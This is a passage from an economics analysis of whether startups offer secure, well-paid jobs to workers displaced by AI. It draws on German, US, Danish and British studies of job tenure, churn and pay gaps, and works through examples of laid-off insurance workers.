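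October's applications are projected to lead to 27,867 new employers within a year of applying. Twelve months of applications at that rate would lead to about 334,000. If the Bureau keeps publishing actual outcomes with the same delay, no one will be able to check the projection until around the start of 2030.

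## How long jobs at young firms last

A job at a startup can continue after the first person to hold it leaves. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports that US firms founded in 1978 or later employed 2.55 million people in 1978 and 45.7 million in 1998, but those totals don't show how long each person stayed. Records that follow individual workers in western Germany show that 61% of those who joined a new firm were still there after one year, 39% after two years and 16% after five.

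### Workers who joined new German firms

Those figures come from Schnabel, Kohaut and Brixy (2008), in *Employment Stability of Entrants in Newly Founded Firms*. They studied people hired between July 1995 and June 1996 by 742 firms that had only just taken on their first employee. They paired each worker with someone of similar age, education and work history who joined an existing firm in the same period. The results for the 427 pairs in western Germany were:

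| Years after joining | Still at the new firm | Still at the existing firm | Became unemployed, new firm | Became unemployed, existing firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 61% | 13% | 8% |
| 2 | 39% | 44% | 19% | 11% |
| 3 | 29% | 38% | 21% | 12% |
| 5 | 16% | 23% | 24% | 12% |

The median worker stayed 575 days at a new firm, only a little less than the 607 days at an existing one. But workers who joined new firms were about twice as likely to become unemployed within five years.

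The workers in each pair were similar, but their employers could differ in size and industry as well as age, so some of the extra unemployment may come from working at a small firm or in an unstable industry.

In eastern Germany, 64% of the people who joined new firms were still there after one year, compared with 43% at existing firms. But most of the "existing" firms were young too, because few eastern firms survived the end of central planning. Only 169 of the 1,621 workers in the comparison group had joined firms founded before 1990. Schnabel and colleagues conclude that joining a firm more than six years old was the best strategy, especially in the east.

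Many American jobs are also short. *Human Capital in Context* (2026) uses the career profiles of 100.6 million US workers and finds that the median completed job lasted 1.83 years. Yet only 14% of workers left their employer in a typical year. Both can be true because short jobs make up a large share of completed jobs but a much smaller share of the jobs people hold at any given time. If one person holds a job for 20 years while ten people in turn hold another for two years each, ten of the 11 completed jobs lasted two years, even though the same person held one of the two positions the whole time.

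When someone like Ana loses her job, she moves from the stable group to the unstable one. Even a job at a long-established employer would be riskier for her than her job at the insurer was, because she would be new there.

### Closures, cuts and churn

A job at a young firm can end because the firm closes or cuts staff. The worker can also leave, or the firm can replace them, while the job continues.

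Young firms often close. Schnabel and colleagues cite an earlier study of young German firms founded at about the same time, in which 22% of those operating in 1997 had closed by 1998 and 43% by 2000. But 77% of the western workers had left their new firm within four years, so many must have left firms that were still open.

Among US employers of all ages, cuts eliminate far more jobs than closures do. In the third quarter of 2023, workplaces that shrank eliminated 4.7% of private-sector jobs, and those that closed eliminated 1.2%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Closures matter more at startups, eliminating about half of their initial jobs within five years.

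*Job Creation, Worker Churning, and Wages at Young Businesses* (Haltiwanger, Hyatt and colleagues, 2012) measures churn by firm age using the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which come largely from employers' payroll reports. The data cover 28 states, with 56% of US nonfarm employment, from the second quarter of 1998 to the first quarter of 2011. The paper counts a firm as young only if it is under two years old.

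| Quarterly rate | Under 2 years old | 2–10 years old | 11 years or older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires | 32–38% | 18–28% | 11–19% |
| Departures | 25–30% | Close to hires | Close to hires |
| Job creation | About 20% | About 10% | About 5% |
| Share of hires that fill new jobs | About 40% | 25–33% | 25–33% |

The hiring and departure rates are shares of everyone who worked at the firms at any time in the quarter, even for a few days. The job creation rate is a share of the average of employment at the start and end of the quarter, so it cannot be subtracted from the hiring rate.

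Young firms also destroyed jobs faster than older ones. Their net job creation was above 10% a quarter in good times and above 6% in the Great Recession, which implies that they destroyed roughly 10 to 12% of their jobs each quarter.

About four in ten hires at young firms filled new jobs, a larger share than at older firms. But young firms hired so many people that they still replaced a larger share of their workforce. At a young firm with a quarterly hiring rate of 35%, the six in ten hires that replace someone equal 21% of the workforce each quarter. At an old firm with a hiring rate of 15%, where about seven in ten hires replace someone, the figure is about 11%.

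Most departures were also churn, in which workers leave jobs that the firm keeps or replaces with other jobs. Even in the Great Recession, job destruction accounted for only 30 to 35% of departures, and its share was no higher at young firms than at older ones.

Not all of those people chose to leave. Suppose a startup with ten employees dismisses its bookkeeper and hires two programmers in the same quarter. Its headcount rises by one, so it counts as having created one job and destroyed none, and the bookkeeper's departure counts as churn. A young firm that changes its business plan could replace much of its staff this way without any job destruction appearing in the data.

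Young firms have high turnover, but small firms in general do not. In August 2025, employers with fewer than 50 people had a turnover rate of 4.9%, compared with 5.7 to 6.1% at larger employers, according to ADP Research's *The big stay is sticking*. A small firm that has been open for decades may therefore be a safer choice for a displaced worker than a startup of the same size.

Turnover has probably been near the bottom of the 2012 study's range recently. Poleg's *Hiring Is Not Job Growth* uses the same Census indicators to calculate that private employers of all ages made 16.4 hires and had 16.3 departures per 100 jobs in the first quarter of 2025, averaged over four quarters. The lowest hiring rates in the 28 states are also about 16 per 100 jobs when converted to the same base. If young firms have followed the general pattern, about 25% of their workers now leave each quarter.

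According to the Census Bureau's *National QWI (NQWI) Data*, figures by firm age typically lag by four quarters, so they should show any effect of AI on turnover at young firms sooner than the annual March counts do.

### The chance of still having the job after two years

Suppose Ana joins a startup and faces the same risk of leaving, s, every quarter. Her chance of still being there after n quarters is:

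Sₙ = (1 − s)ⁿ

If s is 25%, her chance is 32% after one year (0.75⁴), 10% after two (0.75⁸) and 0.3% after five (0.75²⁰). If s is 30%, her chance after two years is 6%.

These results are almost certainly too pessimistic. In western Germany, 39% of the people who joined new firms were still there after two years, which corresponds to a constant risk of only 11% a quarter. Americans probably do change jobs more often than Germans, but the formula also makes three doubtful assumptions:

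- Risk does not fall with time in the job. In western Germany, 39% of workers left their new firm in the first year, 35% of the remainder in the second and 27% of those still left in the third.
- Everyone faces the same risk. A café that fills one position three times in a quarter can record three departures, although its manager may stay for years.
- The firm never gets older. In reality, a startup that survives two years joins an age group with lower turnover.

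*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns that the share of workers retained at the end of a quarter in the Census indicators is not a survival probability.

A more realistic calculation gives each quarter its own risk:

Sₙ = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₙ)

If the risk of Ana's job ending is 25% in the first quarter, 15% in each of the next three and 8% in each of the four after that, she has a 46% chance of still having the job after one year and a 33% chance after two. The later rates are invented, but they show how much a falling risk matters, since her two-year chance would be only 10% if the risk stayed at 25%. For a steady office job, 33% is probably a better guess than 10%.

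### Losing a second job

A displaced worker who joins a startup may soon be displaced again. Krolikowski's results suggest that repeated job losses account for part of the long-run cost of a layoff. In the German plant closures, the hardest-hit workers kept moving between unstable jobs. Neither study shows how often the second job was at a young firm.

*Does working at a start-up pay off?* (Fackler, Hölscher and colleagues, 2021) compares people who joined German startups between 2000 and 2004 with a group who joined firms at least five years old, weighted to have similar characteristics. Over the following ten years, those who joined startups spent fewer days employed and more days receiving benefits. The disadvantage persisted throughout that period and appeared in every group of workers and every type of startup studied.

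Most of these workers had not recently been displaced. The startups averaged 2.6 employees, so the findings may not apply well to a startup that already employs 50 people.

In the earlier western German figures, about 24% of the people who joined new firms became unemployed within five years, 12 percentage points more than at existing firms. To estimate what that extra risk might cost, suppose Ana would earn $70,000 a year at either kind of firm, and a second layoff would leave her without work for six months. Her expected loss from the extra risk would be 12% of $35,000, or $4,200. If the layoff also cut her later pay by 10% for an average of two and a half years, that would add 12% of $17,500, or $2,100.

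The total is $6,300 over five years, before any unemployment benefits. A startup could offset that fairly cheaply by paying her about $1,260 more a year, a raise of less than 2%. But $6,300 is an average. People who do lose a second job lose more than $50,000 each in this example, and the raise would cover only a small part of that.

How they fare after losing that job may also depend on which firm employed them. *The Collapse of Human Capital Ladders in Recessions* (2026) finds that among unemployed people with the same previous wage, those from the most productive firms find work faster and earn more in their next job. A former employee of a struggling startup may therefore have a harder search than someone who left a successful one.

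Fackler and colleagues advise most workers to avoid startups if they can get a decent job at a mature firm, but many displaced workers do not have that choice. For someone who would otherwise spend a year without work, a startup job could be the better option even if it lasts only two years, because people who go a long time without work tend to have the largest earnings losses.

### Recessions and credit

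The 2007–2009 recession hurt young firms much more than the 2001 recession did. Haltiwanger, Hyatt and colleagues found that job destruction at firms under two years old rose in both recessions, but job creation there fell noticeably only in the later one. Job creation then recovered from 18% a quarter in 2009 to 23% in 2011, and young firms were the only age group in which churn rose again.

Firms under two years old still added more jobs than they lost throughout the recession. That did not protect their existing workers, because the total includes all the jobs at firms that had just opened. If one startup lays off ten people in February and another hires ten in March, the two changes cancel out in the total, but the laid-off workers may not get the new jobs.

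In a recession, layoffs rise, while churn falls because fewer people resign when jobs are scarce. A departure is therefore more likely to be a layoff, and a worker who stays at a startup for three years may have wanted to leave after one.

Credit is one reason young firms are vulnerable. *Firm age and job creation in the US* reports that among firms of the same size, new ones carry the most debt relative to their assets, and that owners tend to pay it down over time. It also describes a study of loans backed by the US Small Business Administration, in which younger firms grew more after receiving a loan than older firms of similar size did. The effect was largest at firms that had just begun to hire.

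These studies measure growth, so they give clearer evidence that a shortage of credit reduces hiring at young firms than that it makes existing employees lose their jobs. Still, a startup that cannot borrow has less money to keep staff through a few bad months. If AI layoffs came when lenders were cutting back, displaced workers would find fewer openings at young firms, and the jobs they got would probably be less secure.

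During a downturn, young firms also hire fewer jobless people. At firms up to ten years old, hires of jobless people fell from 11.1% of employment to 9.3% at the start of the 2020 recession.

### Who benefits from changing jobs

High turnover can benefit workers. Haltiwanger, Hyatt and colleagues argue that churn helps people find jobs that suit them better, citing a 1990 study by Jovanovic and Moffitt. They also cite Topel and Ward's 1992 research on young men, which found that changing jobs accounts for much of the growth in earnings early in a career. ADP Research makes a similar point about the current market in *What small employers are telling us about the labor market*, warning that very low turnover can eventually slow wage growth and leave fewer openings for newcomers.

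The German data partly support this view. Of every 100 people who joined new firms in western Germany, 84 left within five years but only 24 became unemployed, so at least 60 left without becoming unemployed, and many of them may have gone to better jobs. But of every 100 who joined existing firms, 77 left and 12 became unemployed. People who joined new firms were therefore twice as likely to become unemployed, but not much more likely to make the kind of move that might raise their pay.

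The argument best fits someone like a 24-year-old programmer, who has little seniority to lose, has not yet learned which work suits her, and can resign from a startup when a better offer arrives. It also applies to some displaced workers. Most people laid off in Washington State had not found an equally good match five years later, so a startup job could help them if it taught them a useful skill or led to a better employer.

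This argument is much less convincing for a 58-year-old claims processor whose startup employer closes after 18 months. She has to look for work again while unemployed, at an age when jobs are harder to find, and she has fewer working years left to benefit from a better match.

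## What young firms pay the same worker

Young firms pay much less than older firms on average, rather than paying more to make up for short jobs. *Pay, Employment, and Dynamics of Young Firms* (Babina, Ma and colleagues, 2019) finds that workers at firms up to three years old earned about 26% less than workers at older firms in three US states between 1990 and 2006. Most of that gap exists because young firms employ people who would earn less anywhere, and most of the rest is because young firms are small.

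The estimate comes from Census Bureau records covering 7.1 million workers and 345,000 firms. Babina and colleagues chose Vermont, Maryland and Colorado to represent states where young firms account for a small, typical and large share of jobs, respectively. The records do not include hours worked, so some of the 26% may reflect part-time work.

The US pay gap grew during the 2000s. Haltiwanger and colleagues' 2012 briefing on 28 states found that, just before the 2001 recession, workers at firms under two years old earned about 85% as much as workers at firms at least 11 years old. By early 2011, the figure had fallen to 70%. Both figures cover only people who worked for the whole quarter, so high turnover at young firms does not explain the decline.

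Much of the decline came from a change in the kinds of firms people started. If more startups are cafés and fewer are software companies, average pay at startups falls even if both kinds of firm pay the same as before. When Haltiwanger and colleagues held the mix of industries at its 1999 level, the decline was much smaller. Even then, all of the decade's growth in real earnings occurred at established firms.

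The gap is smaller in more recent British data. *Risky Business?* (Adrjan, 2018) found that from 2002 to 2015, hourly wages were 12.6% lower at firms up to three years old than at firms at least ten years old. The older firms also offered longer hours, so the gap in weekly pay was wider.

### The same worker at different firms

To find out how much of the US gap comes from who works at young firms, Babina and colleagues used the same kind of model as the Washington State study of displaced workers, with a term added for the firm's age:

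ln wᵢₜ = αᵢ + ψⱼ + γYⱼₜ + ηₜ + βXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

As in that study, αᵢ is the worker's baseline, ψⱼ is the employer's general pay level and εᵢₜ is what remains, but wᵢₜ is quarterly earnings instead of an hourly wage. The other terms are:

- Yⱼₜ is 1 if employer j is no more than three years old in year t, and 0 otherwise.
- γ is the young-firm pay gap.
- ηₜ is whatever raised or lowered everyone's pay that year.
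- βXᵢₜ adjusts for the worker's age, which affects pay differently at different levels of education.

They began with only the year and the firm's age, then added the other terms step by step. They also repeated each step while comparing firms with the same number of employees:

| What the comparison holds fixed | Pay at young firms relative to older firms | The same, at firms of equal size |
|---|---|---|
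| Year | −26.4% | −12.3% |
| Year and worker | −8.3% | −1.4% |
| Year, worker, and worker's age and education | −7.5% | −0.8% |
| All of these and the employer's general pay level | +0.7% | +1.7% |

The gap shrinks from 26.4% to 8.3% because people who work at young firms also tend to earn less when they work at older ones. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in firm size. The same person earns only 0.8% less at a young firm than at an older firm with the same number of employees (right-hand column).

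College graduates also earned less at young firms. With the worker, age and education held fixed, the gap was 8.5% for college graduates overall and 8.7% for those in technology industries.

Workers who came to a young firm from a workplace that had closed earned 5.4% less than the model predicted they would at an older firm. The gap was larger, at 7.4%, for workers whose previous workplace was still open. But the model bases its prediction partly on pay before the closure, so the 5.4% may include some of the pay workers lost because their earlier job ended.

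### Why the premium disappears for a job seeker

The last row of the table seems to show that young firms pay slightly more than older ones. Babina and colleagues conclude that their findings overturn the conventional wisdom that older employers pay more, but that conclusion doesn't hold for someone choosing between two job offers.

Suppose a software startup pays a support agent $50,000 in its second year and an identical agent $49,650 in its eighth, after adjusting for general wage growth. An old insurance company pays the same kind of agent $54,000 in both years. A model that includes each employer's general pay level compares the startup's pay in year two with its pay in year eight, and so estimates a premium of 0.7% for year two. But an agent with offers from both companies in the startup's second year would earn 7.4% less at the startup.

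The model can compare a firm's early wages with its later ones only if the firm survives past the young stage. A firm that closes at age two has no later wages, so it doesn't contribute to the estimated premium. Only 42% of the new firms in the study survived for five years.

The 0.7% premium suggests that being new doesn't make a firm pay less. Young firms pay less because so many of them are the kind that pays little at any age. A displaced worker who accepts a low wage at a startup therefore has little reason to expect that pay will catch up with other firms' simply because the startup gets older.

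### Small firms and young firms in Denmark

Danish records allow a closer look at firm age and size. Wages are also easier to compare in Denmark, because the state provides health insurance and pensions that many American workers get from their employers.

Burton, Dahl and Sorenson (2018), in *Do Start-Ups Pay Less?*, studied people other than founders who had joined a firm within the past year, so nobody in the comparison had built up seniority. They matched each new hire with two people of the same sex, age, education level and previous occupation who had joined a large, established firm in the same year. One had earned slightly more than the new hire in the year before, and the other slightly less. Matching on earlier pay removes much of the influence of traits that are hard to observe, such as social skills, because those traits should affect both earlier and later pay.

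The table shows how much each type of firm paid compared with a firm that had at least 250 employees and was at least nine years old:

| Employees | 1–2 years old | 3–4 years old | 5–8 years old | 9 years or older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | −16.4% | −18.5% | −18.6% | −17.5% |
| 11–49 | −4.5% | −5.9% | −6.0% | −6.9% |
| 50–249 | −0.6% | −1.3% | −1.4% | −1.9% |
| 250 or more | +9.9% | +4.2% | +2.1% | 0 |

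In every row, the youngest firms paid more than the oldest. But size mattered far more than age, and nearly 90% of the youngest firms had ten employees or fewer. A typical startup therefore paid about 16% less than a large, established firm.

The typical startup job paid better than that, because firms with ten employees or fewer made only about half of the hires in the youngest group. Weighting the first column by the number of hires gives an average gap of about 8%. The gap is only about 3.5% relative to the average hire at a firm nine years or older, because many older firms are small too.

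Burton and colleagues found much the same pattern among people whose previous workplace had closed. Moving from a firm with five employees to one with 250 raised their pay by about 24%, while moving from a one-year-old firm to a ten-year-old one lowered it by about 5%. A startup's size is therefore probably a better guide than its age to how well it will pay a displaced worker.

Burton and colleagues suggest two reasons why large young firms pay a premium. Workers may want compensation for the risk that the firm will fail, or firms that need many people quickly may have to outbid other employers. Controlling for each firm's later growth reduced the effect of firm age by about a quarter, so fast hiring explains at most part of that effect.

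### Ten years after joining a startup

Starting salaries are a poor guide to what workers earn after a startup closes or they move on. In *Do Startup Employees Earn More in the Long Run?*, Sorenson, Dahl and colleagues (2021) tracked Danes' earnings for ten years after they changed jobs, including at later employers. Those who joined startups earned about 17% less over the decade than those who joined large, established firms. About half of that gap came from differences between the workers who joined each type of firm.

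The 2019 draft, *Do startup employees earn more in the long-run?* (Sorenson, Dahl and colleagues), defines a startup as a firm up to four years old and excludes owners and people who had worked there since its first day. The 17% gap amounts to about $58,000 over ten years. It falls to about 8%, or $27,000, with the same kind of matching that Burton and colleagues used.

People who joined a startup with fewer than 50 employees earned 10% less over the decade than similar people at large, established firms, and the loss lasted at least 20 years. Those who joined a startup that already had at least 50 employees earned about 2% more over the decade, but that gain disappeared after about four years.

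Only about 2% of Danish startups reach 50 employees before their fifth year, but they account for a third of startup employment, so a job at one is easier to find than their small share of startups would imply. Workers can also see how many people a startup already employs, which is easier than predicting whether one with six employees will grow.

People who joined small, older firms earned 9% less than those at large, established firms, almost the same gap as for people who joined small startups. If a displaced worker's realistic alternative to a small startup is a small, older firm, the two differ little in long-run pay.

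The ten-year results of joining a small startup depended heavily on what happened next:

| After joining a startup with fewer than 50 employees | Share of workers | Ten-year earnings relative to a large, established firm |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed, and the firm remained small | 45% | −1.5% |
| Stayed, and the firm grew large | 3% | +2% |
| Moved to another small startup | 27% | −21% |
| Moved to a small, older firm | 12% | −12% |
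| Started a business | 7% | −22% |

Workers who stayed lost little, even though most of their firms never grew. The large losses were among workers who left, many of whom were unemployed before their next job. Sorenson and colleagues found that time out of work accounts for about 80% of the early employees' total loss. Unemployment may not have caused all of that, since people who struggle at work for reasons that don't appear in the records may be more likely both to lose a job and to earn less in the next one.

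Few early employees later moved to large firms. Sorenson and colleagues suspect this is because people at small startups learn a little of everything, while large firms want specialists. Someone who did the accounts, hired staff and answered customers' emails may not fit any job that a bank advertises. This is a guess, because the records don't show what people did at work. The few who reached large, established firms earned slightly more than similar colleagues.

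These results also point to a weakness in the American estimates, which use a fixed baseline for each worker and measure the pay gap only while the worker is at a young firm. If a startup job also lowers pay at later employers, the baseline will be too low, and the gap at the startup will look smaller than it was.

The Danish ten-year figures already include the cost of later unemployment, so adding the estimated cost of a second layoff would count the same loss twice.

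### Higher starting pay, smaller raises

In Britain, most of the raw gap comes from how long people have been in their jobs, because workers at young firms have had less time there to get raises. When Adrjan compared only new hires, young firms paid 2.5% more, rather than 12.6% less.

That is closer to the comparison a displaced worker faces, who will start without seniority at any firm. But new hires at different firms can still differ. Once Adrjan adjusted for the firm's size and industry, the type of job, and the worker's age, experience and past wages, young and mature firms paid new hires about the same. Adrjan also followed the same people as they joined firms of different ages, and found that young firms paid them 1.4% more.

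Adrjan also looked at workers whose previous employer had shut down. Those who joined young firms had starting pay 2.1% higher than those who joined mature firms of similar size in the same industry. But only 588 displaced workers had joined a young firm, and the difference is not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that young firms pay displaced workers a premium. The estimate also leaves out the lower pay that comes with joining a smaller firm.

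The premium did not last. After people joined a young firm, their real wages fell on average, while the wages of people who joined mature firms rose. Some of that difference came from people who later changed jobs, but even among those who stayed with the same employer, wages grew more slowly at young firms. Over five years, staying at a mature firm paid better than staying at a young one unless a worker discounted future pay by more than 50% a year.

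Pay in the United States follows a weaker version of this pattern. Babina and colleagues held the worker and the employer's general pay level fixed and found that new hires at young firms earned 3.4% more than new hires at older firms. The difference was only 1.4% for workers with three years in the job.

A displaced worker who compares only starting salaries could therefore make the wrong choice. Suppose a startup offers $71,000 and an older firm offers $70,000. If the startup's pay stays flat and the older firm's pay grows by 1.5% a year after inflation, the older firm pays more from the second year on.

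### Why promising startups have to pay more

Babina and colleagues explain the premium at young firms as compensation for the risk that the firm will close. In their model, workers and firms bargain over pay:

- Pay at an old firm = βP + (1 − β)B
- Pay at a young firm = βP + (1 − β)B / (1 − x)

P is what the worker produces, B is what being without the job is worth to the worker, β is the worker's bargaining power, and x is the chance that the young firm closes. If P is $100,000, B is $40,000, β is 0.5 and x is 5%, the old firm pays $70,000 and the young firm pays about $71,050, or 1.5% more.

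A rough check gives the same answer. Young firms close about 5 percentage points more often per year than older ones, and unemployment lasted 16 weeks on average during the study period. The expected loss is therefore 5% of 16/52, or about 1.5% of a year's pay, which is close to the 1.7% premium in the data. However, this counts only the wages missed while looking for work. It leaves out the lower pay that often follows for years, so a 1.5% premium would not fully compensate someone who takes a big pay cut after a second layoff.

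The economist Seula Kim has a different explanation, which also accounts for why some young firms pay more than others. In Kim's model, workers judge a firm's prospects by its past results, and a young firm has few. Suppose a 20-year-old firm and a two-year-old firm have both done very well so far, and each will give its staff a $10,000 raise next year if it keeps doing well. Workers put the chance of a raise at 95% for the old firm but only 70% for the young one. The expected raises are $9,500 and $7,000, so the young firm has to offer $2,500 more now to attract the same person.

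The effect reverses for firms with poor results. Workers might give an old firm with a long record of losses a 5% chance of recovering, and a young firm with one bad year a 30% chance. The young firm can then pay $2,500 less than the old one because its workers think a raise is more likely.

The British data fit both explanations fairly well. In industries where young firms are especially likely to close, they pay new hires relatively more. Young firms that later rank in the most productive quarter of all firms pay new hires about 6% more than young firms that end up in the bottom quarter. A generous offer may therefore be a modest sign that a startup will do well. But only 8% of young British firms are in the top quarter for productivity, and 56% are in the bottom quarter.

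In research on MIT graduates, J. Daniel Kim found that startups with venture capital paid 8 to 13% more than established firms. Much of that premium seems to reflect whom they hire, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when Kim compared offers made to the same graduate. These startups compete for talent by matching what large companies pay. That helps a displaced engineer whom they want to hire, but we can infer little from it about the prospects of a claims processor.

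### Benefits, health insurance and equity

Wages make up a smaller share of compensation in the United States than in Denmark. Sorenson and colleagues cite research showing that older and larger American firms offer better benefits, including health insurance and retirement plans. The American pay gap therefore probably understates how much less young firms offer in total compensation.

Suppose an older firm and a startup both offer a salary of $75,000. The older firm also pays $8,000 a year toward health insurance and $3,000 into a retirement account, while the startup pays $4,000 toward health insurance and offers no retirement plan. The startup's total package is worth $79,000, about 8% less than the older firm's $86,000. The difference matters most to people with families or medical conditions, and many displaced workers are old enough to have both.

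Insurance that comes with a job also makes losing the job more expensive. Sorenson and colleagues note that people who lose their insurance along with their job may settle for a worse job to end their unemployment sooner. A startup with a good health plan but only enough cash for six months may offer less security than its benefits suggest.

Some startups offer equity, meaning shares or options to buy them later at a set price. Equity rarely pays off, though it could in principle make up for a low salary. Sorenson and colleagues cite a survey by the brokerage firm Schwab, which covered people who receive equity from any kind of employer. The median package was worth $21,000, or $5,250 a year when spread over four years. Startup shares can also be impossible to sell for years, and if the startup fails, the worker loses the job and the shares become worthless.

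The American pay data include some equity, because stock options usually appear as earnings when workers exercise them. The Danish data include little, because Danish taxes have made equity unattractive and most private companies pay bonuses instead. A large payout from a successful American startup could therefore exceed anything in the Danish results, but few employees receive one.

### A worker who used to earn $80,000

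Ben earned $80,000 at a large insurer before it laid him off. Two years later, he would be earning $84,000 if he still worked there. (All amounts are after inflation.) In Washington State, displaced workers who moved to an employer with the same pay premium earned about 16% less than expected after two years, so suppose that a large, established firm now offers him $70,600. Applying the Danish gaps for firms one or two years old to that offer gives:

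| Ben's new employer | Pay | Compared with his old wage | Compared with his pay without the layoff | Compared with the large, established firm's offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, established firm | $70,600 | −12% | −16% | 0 |
| Startup with 1–10 employees | $59,000 | −26% | −30% | −16% |
| Average startup job | $64,800 | −19% | −23% | −8% |
| Startup with 250 or more employees | $77,500 | −3% | −8% | +10% |

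In the average startup job, Ben earns $19,200 less than he would have without the layoff. About $13,400 of that loss comes from losing his old job, and he would have the same loss at the large firm. Only the remaining $5,800 comes from working at a startup.

Ben would earn more at the largest startups than at the large, established firm, but still less than he did before the layoff. A startup would have to pay 19% more than the established firm to bring him up to $84,000. The highest estimate for venture-backed startups is 13% more, which would bring him to about $79,700.

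The figures are only a rough guide because they combine a Danish pay gap with an American layoff loss and predate generative AI, which may have changed what startups pay. Slower raises at young firms could widen the gap over time. If Ben could otherwise earn $70,600 a year for ten years, the Danish long-run gap of about 8% would cost him roughly $55,000.

The last column also assumes that a large firm would hire him. If his only other offer comes from an older firm with fewer than ten employees, the Danish estimates imply he would earn about $58,200 there, $800 less than at the smallest startup.

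## Whom new firms hire, and displaced workers who start firms

Wages at young firms matter only to the displaced workers who get jobs there. Young firms have younger staff than older firms, which looks discouraging for someone laid off at 55. But they also hire an unusually large share of people whose last workplace closed, and some displaced workers start their own firms.

### The age of young firms' staff

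Ouimet and Zarutskie (2013), in *Who Works for Startups?*, found that between 1992 and 2004, people aged 25 to 34 made up about 27% of the staff at US firms up to five years old, and less than 18% at firms more than 20 years old. People over 45 made up less than 30% of the staff at the young firms and almost half at the older ones.

Young firms have younger staff partly because all their workers were hired recently, and young people change jobs most often. After adjusting for size, industry and state, Ouimet and Zarutskie found that the share of staff aged 25 to 34 was 9 percentage points higher at young firms than at the oldest ones, but only 3 points higher among new hires. The share of new hires aged 45 to 54 was about the same at firms of every age, while the share aged 55 or older tended to be higher at older firms.

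A 50-year-old job seeker therefore has less reason to rule out young firms than the age of their staff suggests. But the figures cover only people who were hired. Older applicants may have good chances if few of them apply to startups, but if many apply, the same share of hires would mean that startups reject most of them.

The average employee earned 6.2% less at young firms, after adjusting for the firm's size, industry and state, but the gap varied greatly with age:

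| Employee's age | Pay at firms up to five years old, relative to firms over 20 years old |
|---|---|
| 25–34 | +3.1% |
| 35–44 | +2.0% |
| 45–54 | Almost −10% |
| 55 or older | Nearly −24% |

The last row probably overstates the problem for displaced workers, because much of the gap may reflect seniority that they have already lost.

New hires are a better comparison, and among them the pattern reverses. Older people who joined young firms earned more than those who joined old ones. But the advantage shrinks when first-year firms are excluded, so Ouimet and Zarutskie suspect that some of these well-paid "hires" are founders paying themselves.

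Startups that opened with more staff aged 25 to 34, and fewer aged 55 or older, were more likely to raise venture capital later. Venture-backed startups tend to pay well, so the startups best able to match older workers' previous salaries may be among the least likely to employ them.

### People whom established firms turn away

Young firms also hire people whom other employers avoid. Hwang and Wallskog (2026), in *The Role of Young Firms as Employers of Marginalized Workers*, used records from Arizona, Maryland, New Jersey and Wisconsin for 2010 to 2017. They found that 12% of workers with a recent criminal conviction had jobs at young firms, compared with 7% of other workers. People also became more likely to work at a young firm after their first conviction. Among those who worked in every year of the study, the chance rose by 1 percentage point, about a fifth of the average rate.

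Hwang and Wallskog think this happens because established firms get the first pick of applicants. Suppose an insurer and a startup each need five clerks, and both prefer people without a criminal record. Twelve people are looking for work, and eight of them have no record. All twelve apply to the insurer first because they know its name and it pays more. After the insurer hires five of the eight, only three people without records are left for the startup's five jobs, so it must hire two people with records or leave two jobs empty.

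The data fit this explanation. The pattern is strongest for serious offenses, such as felonies, which employers especially want to screen out. It is weaker where laws stop employers from asking about criminal history early in hiring, and where workers are scarce and established firms lower their standards. Young firms don't seem to be much more tolerant in principle, since their job ads mention background checks only about 5% less often than those of older firms.

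Established firms may also pass over a 58-year-old, or someone who has been out of work for a year. Young firms could then be a useful fallback for older displaced workers, especially in a weak job market. But claims processors may have less to offer any employer if software can now do their main task, whereas a criminal conviction doesn't make someone worse at processing claims.

A wave of layoffs would also give startups more applicants to choose from. In the example, if the insurer stopped hiring, the startup could fill all five jobs with people who had no record. *Hiring Opportunities for New Firms and the Business Cycle* (Brixy and Murmann, 2024) found that the average new firm hired its first employees more easily if it opened during a crisis. These firms grew by hiring people at the start of their careers, which is not encouraging for older workers.

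### Workers whose last workplace closed

German records address the question more directly because they identify people whose workplace had just closed. *Do startups provide employment opportunities for disadvantaged workers?* (Fackler, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) examined about two million hires in western Germany between 2003 and 2014. Among experienced workers who joined a workplace in its first five years, 15% came from a workplace that had closed, compared with less than 8% of those who joined an older workplace.

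After adjustment for age, education, industry and other characteristics, people from closed workplaces were 12 percentage points more likely than other hires to have joined a young workplace. This figure is hard to interpret because the study sampled young workplaces at twice the rate of older ones. When the raw numbers are corrected for this, about 30% of people hired after a closure appear to have joined a young workplace, compared with about 16% of other experienced hires.

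Some of these moves may not have been to truly new employers. The study counts a workplace as new if it opened with three or fewer employees, even if they had all worked together before. If a shopkeeper closes one store and opens another with the same two assistants, the assistants could appear in the data as displaced workers who found jobs at a startup.

Age made little difference to whether people had joined a young workplace. In the full sample, people over 50 were about 1 percentage point more likely to have done so than those aged 31 to 50. The difference was not statistically significant among experienced workers, and it reversed when the comparison included only workplaces with up to 20 employees.

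No study seems to have followed displaced workers of different ages into young and older firms. The German study looks at age and closures separately, and the American study of employee age does not identify displaced workers. It is therefore unclear whether young firms hire laid-off 55-year-olds as readily as laid-off 35-year-olds.

The German data also include starting pay for full-time workers, adjusted for workplace size. Among men with mid-level qualifications who moved straight from another job, those aged 31 to 50 earned about 2.5% less at young workplaces than at older ones. Men over 50 earned about 5% less, while women over 50 earned about the same at both. These gaps are far smaller than the American gap of 24%, as one would expect if much of the American gap reflects seniority. The study does not report a separate pay gap for people whose workplace had closed.

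The Swedish study *New firms as employers* (Nyström and Zhetibaeva Elvung, 2015) compares forced and voluntary job changes. It found that 40% of people who moved to a new firm took a pay cut, compared with 31% of those who moved to an existing one. But being forced to change jobs lowered pay by about as much at both kinds of firm. Displaced workers at new firms therefore seem to bear the loss from displacement and the loss from joining a new firm, with no further loss from the combination, which supports the way Ben's losses were added up.

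Results from France and Portugal are more encouraging. OECD's *Do start-ups provide better jobs?* (2025) reports that young firms there pay similar workers at least as much as older firms do and offer equally secure contracts. But even a permanent contract offers limited protection if the firm closes.

### Places that recover without their displaced workers

Adelino, Ma and Robinson (2017), in *Firm Age, Investment Opportunities, and Job Creation*, studied changes in local incomes in the United States that came from how each area's manufacturing industries were doing nationally. When incomes rose, restaurants, shops and similar local businesses had more customers, and new firms created most of the net new jobs in these local sectors.

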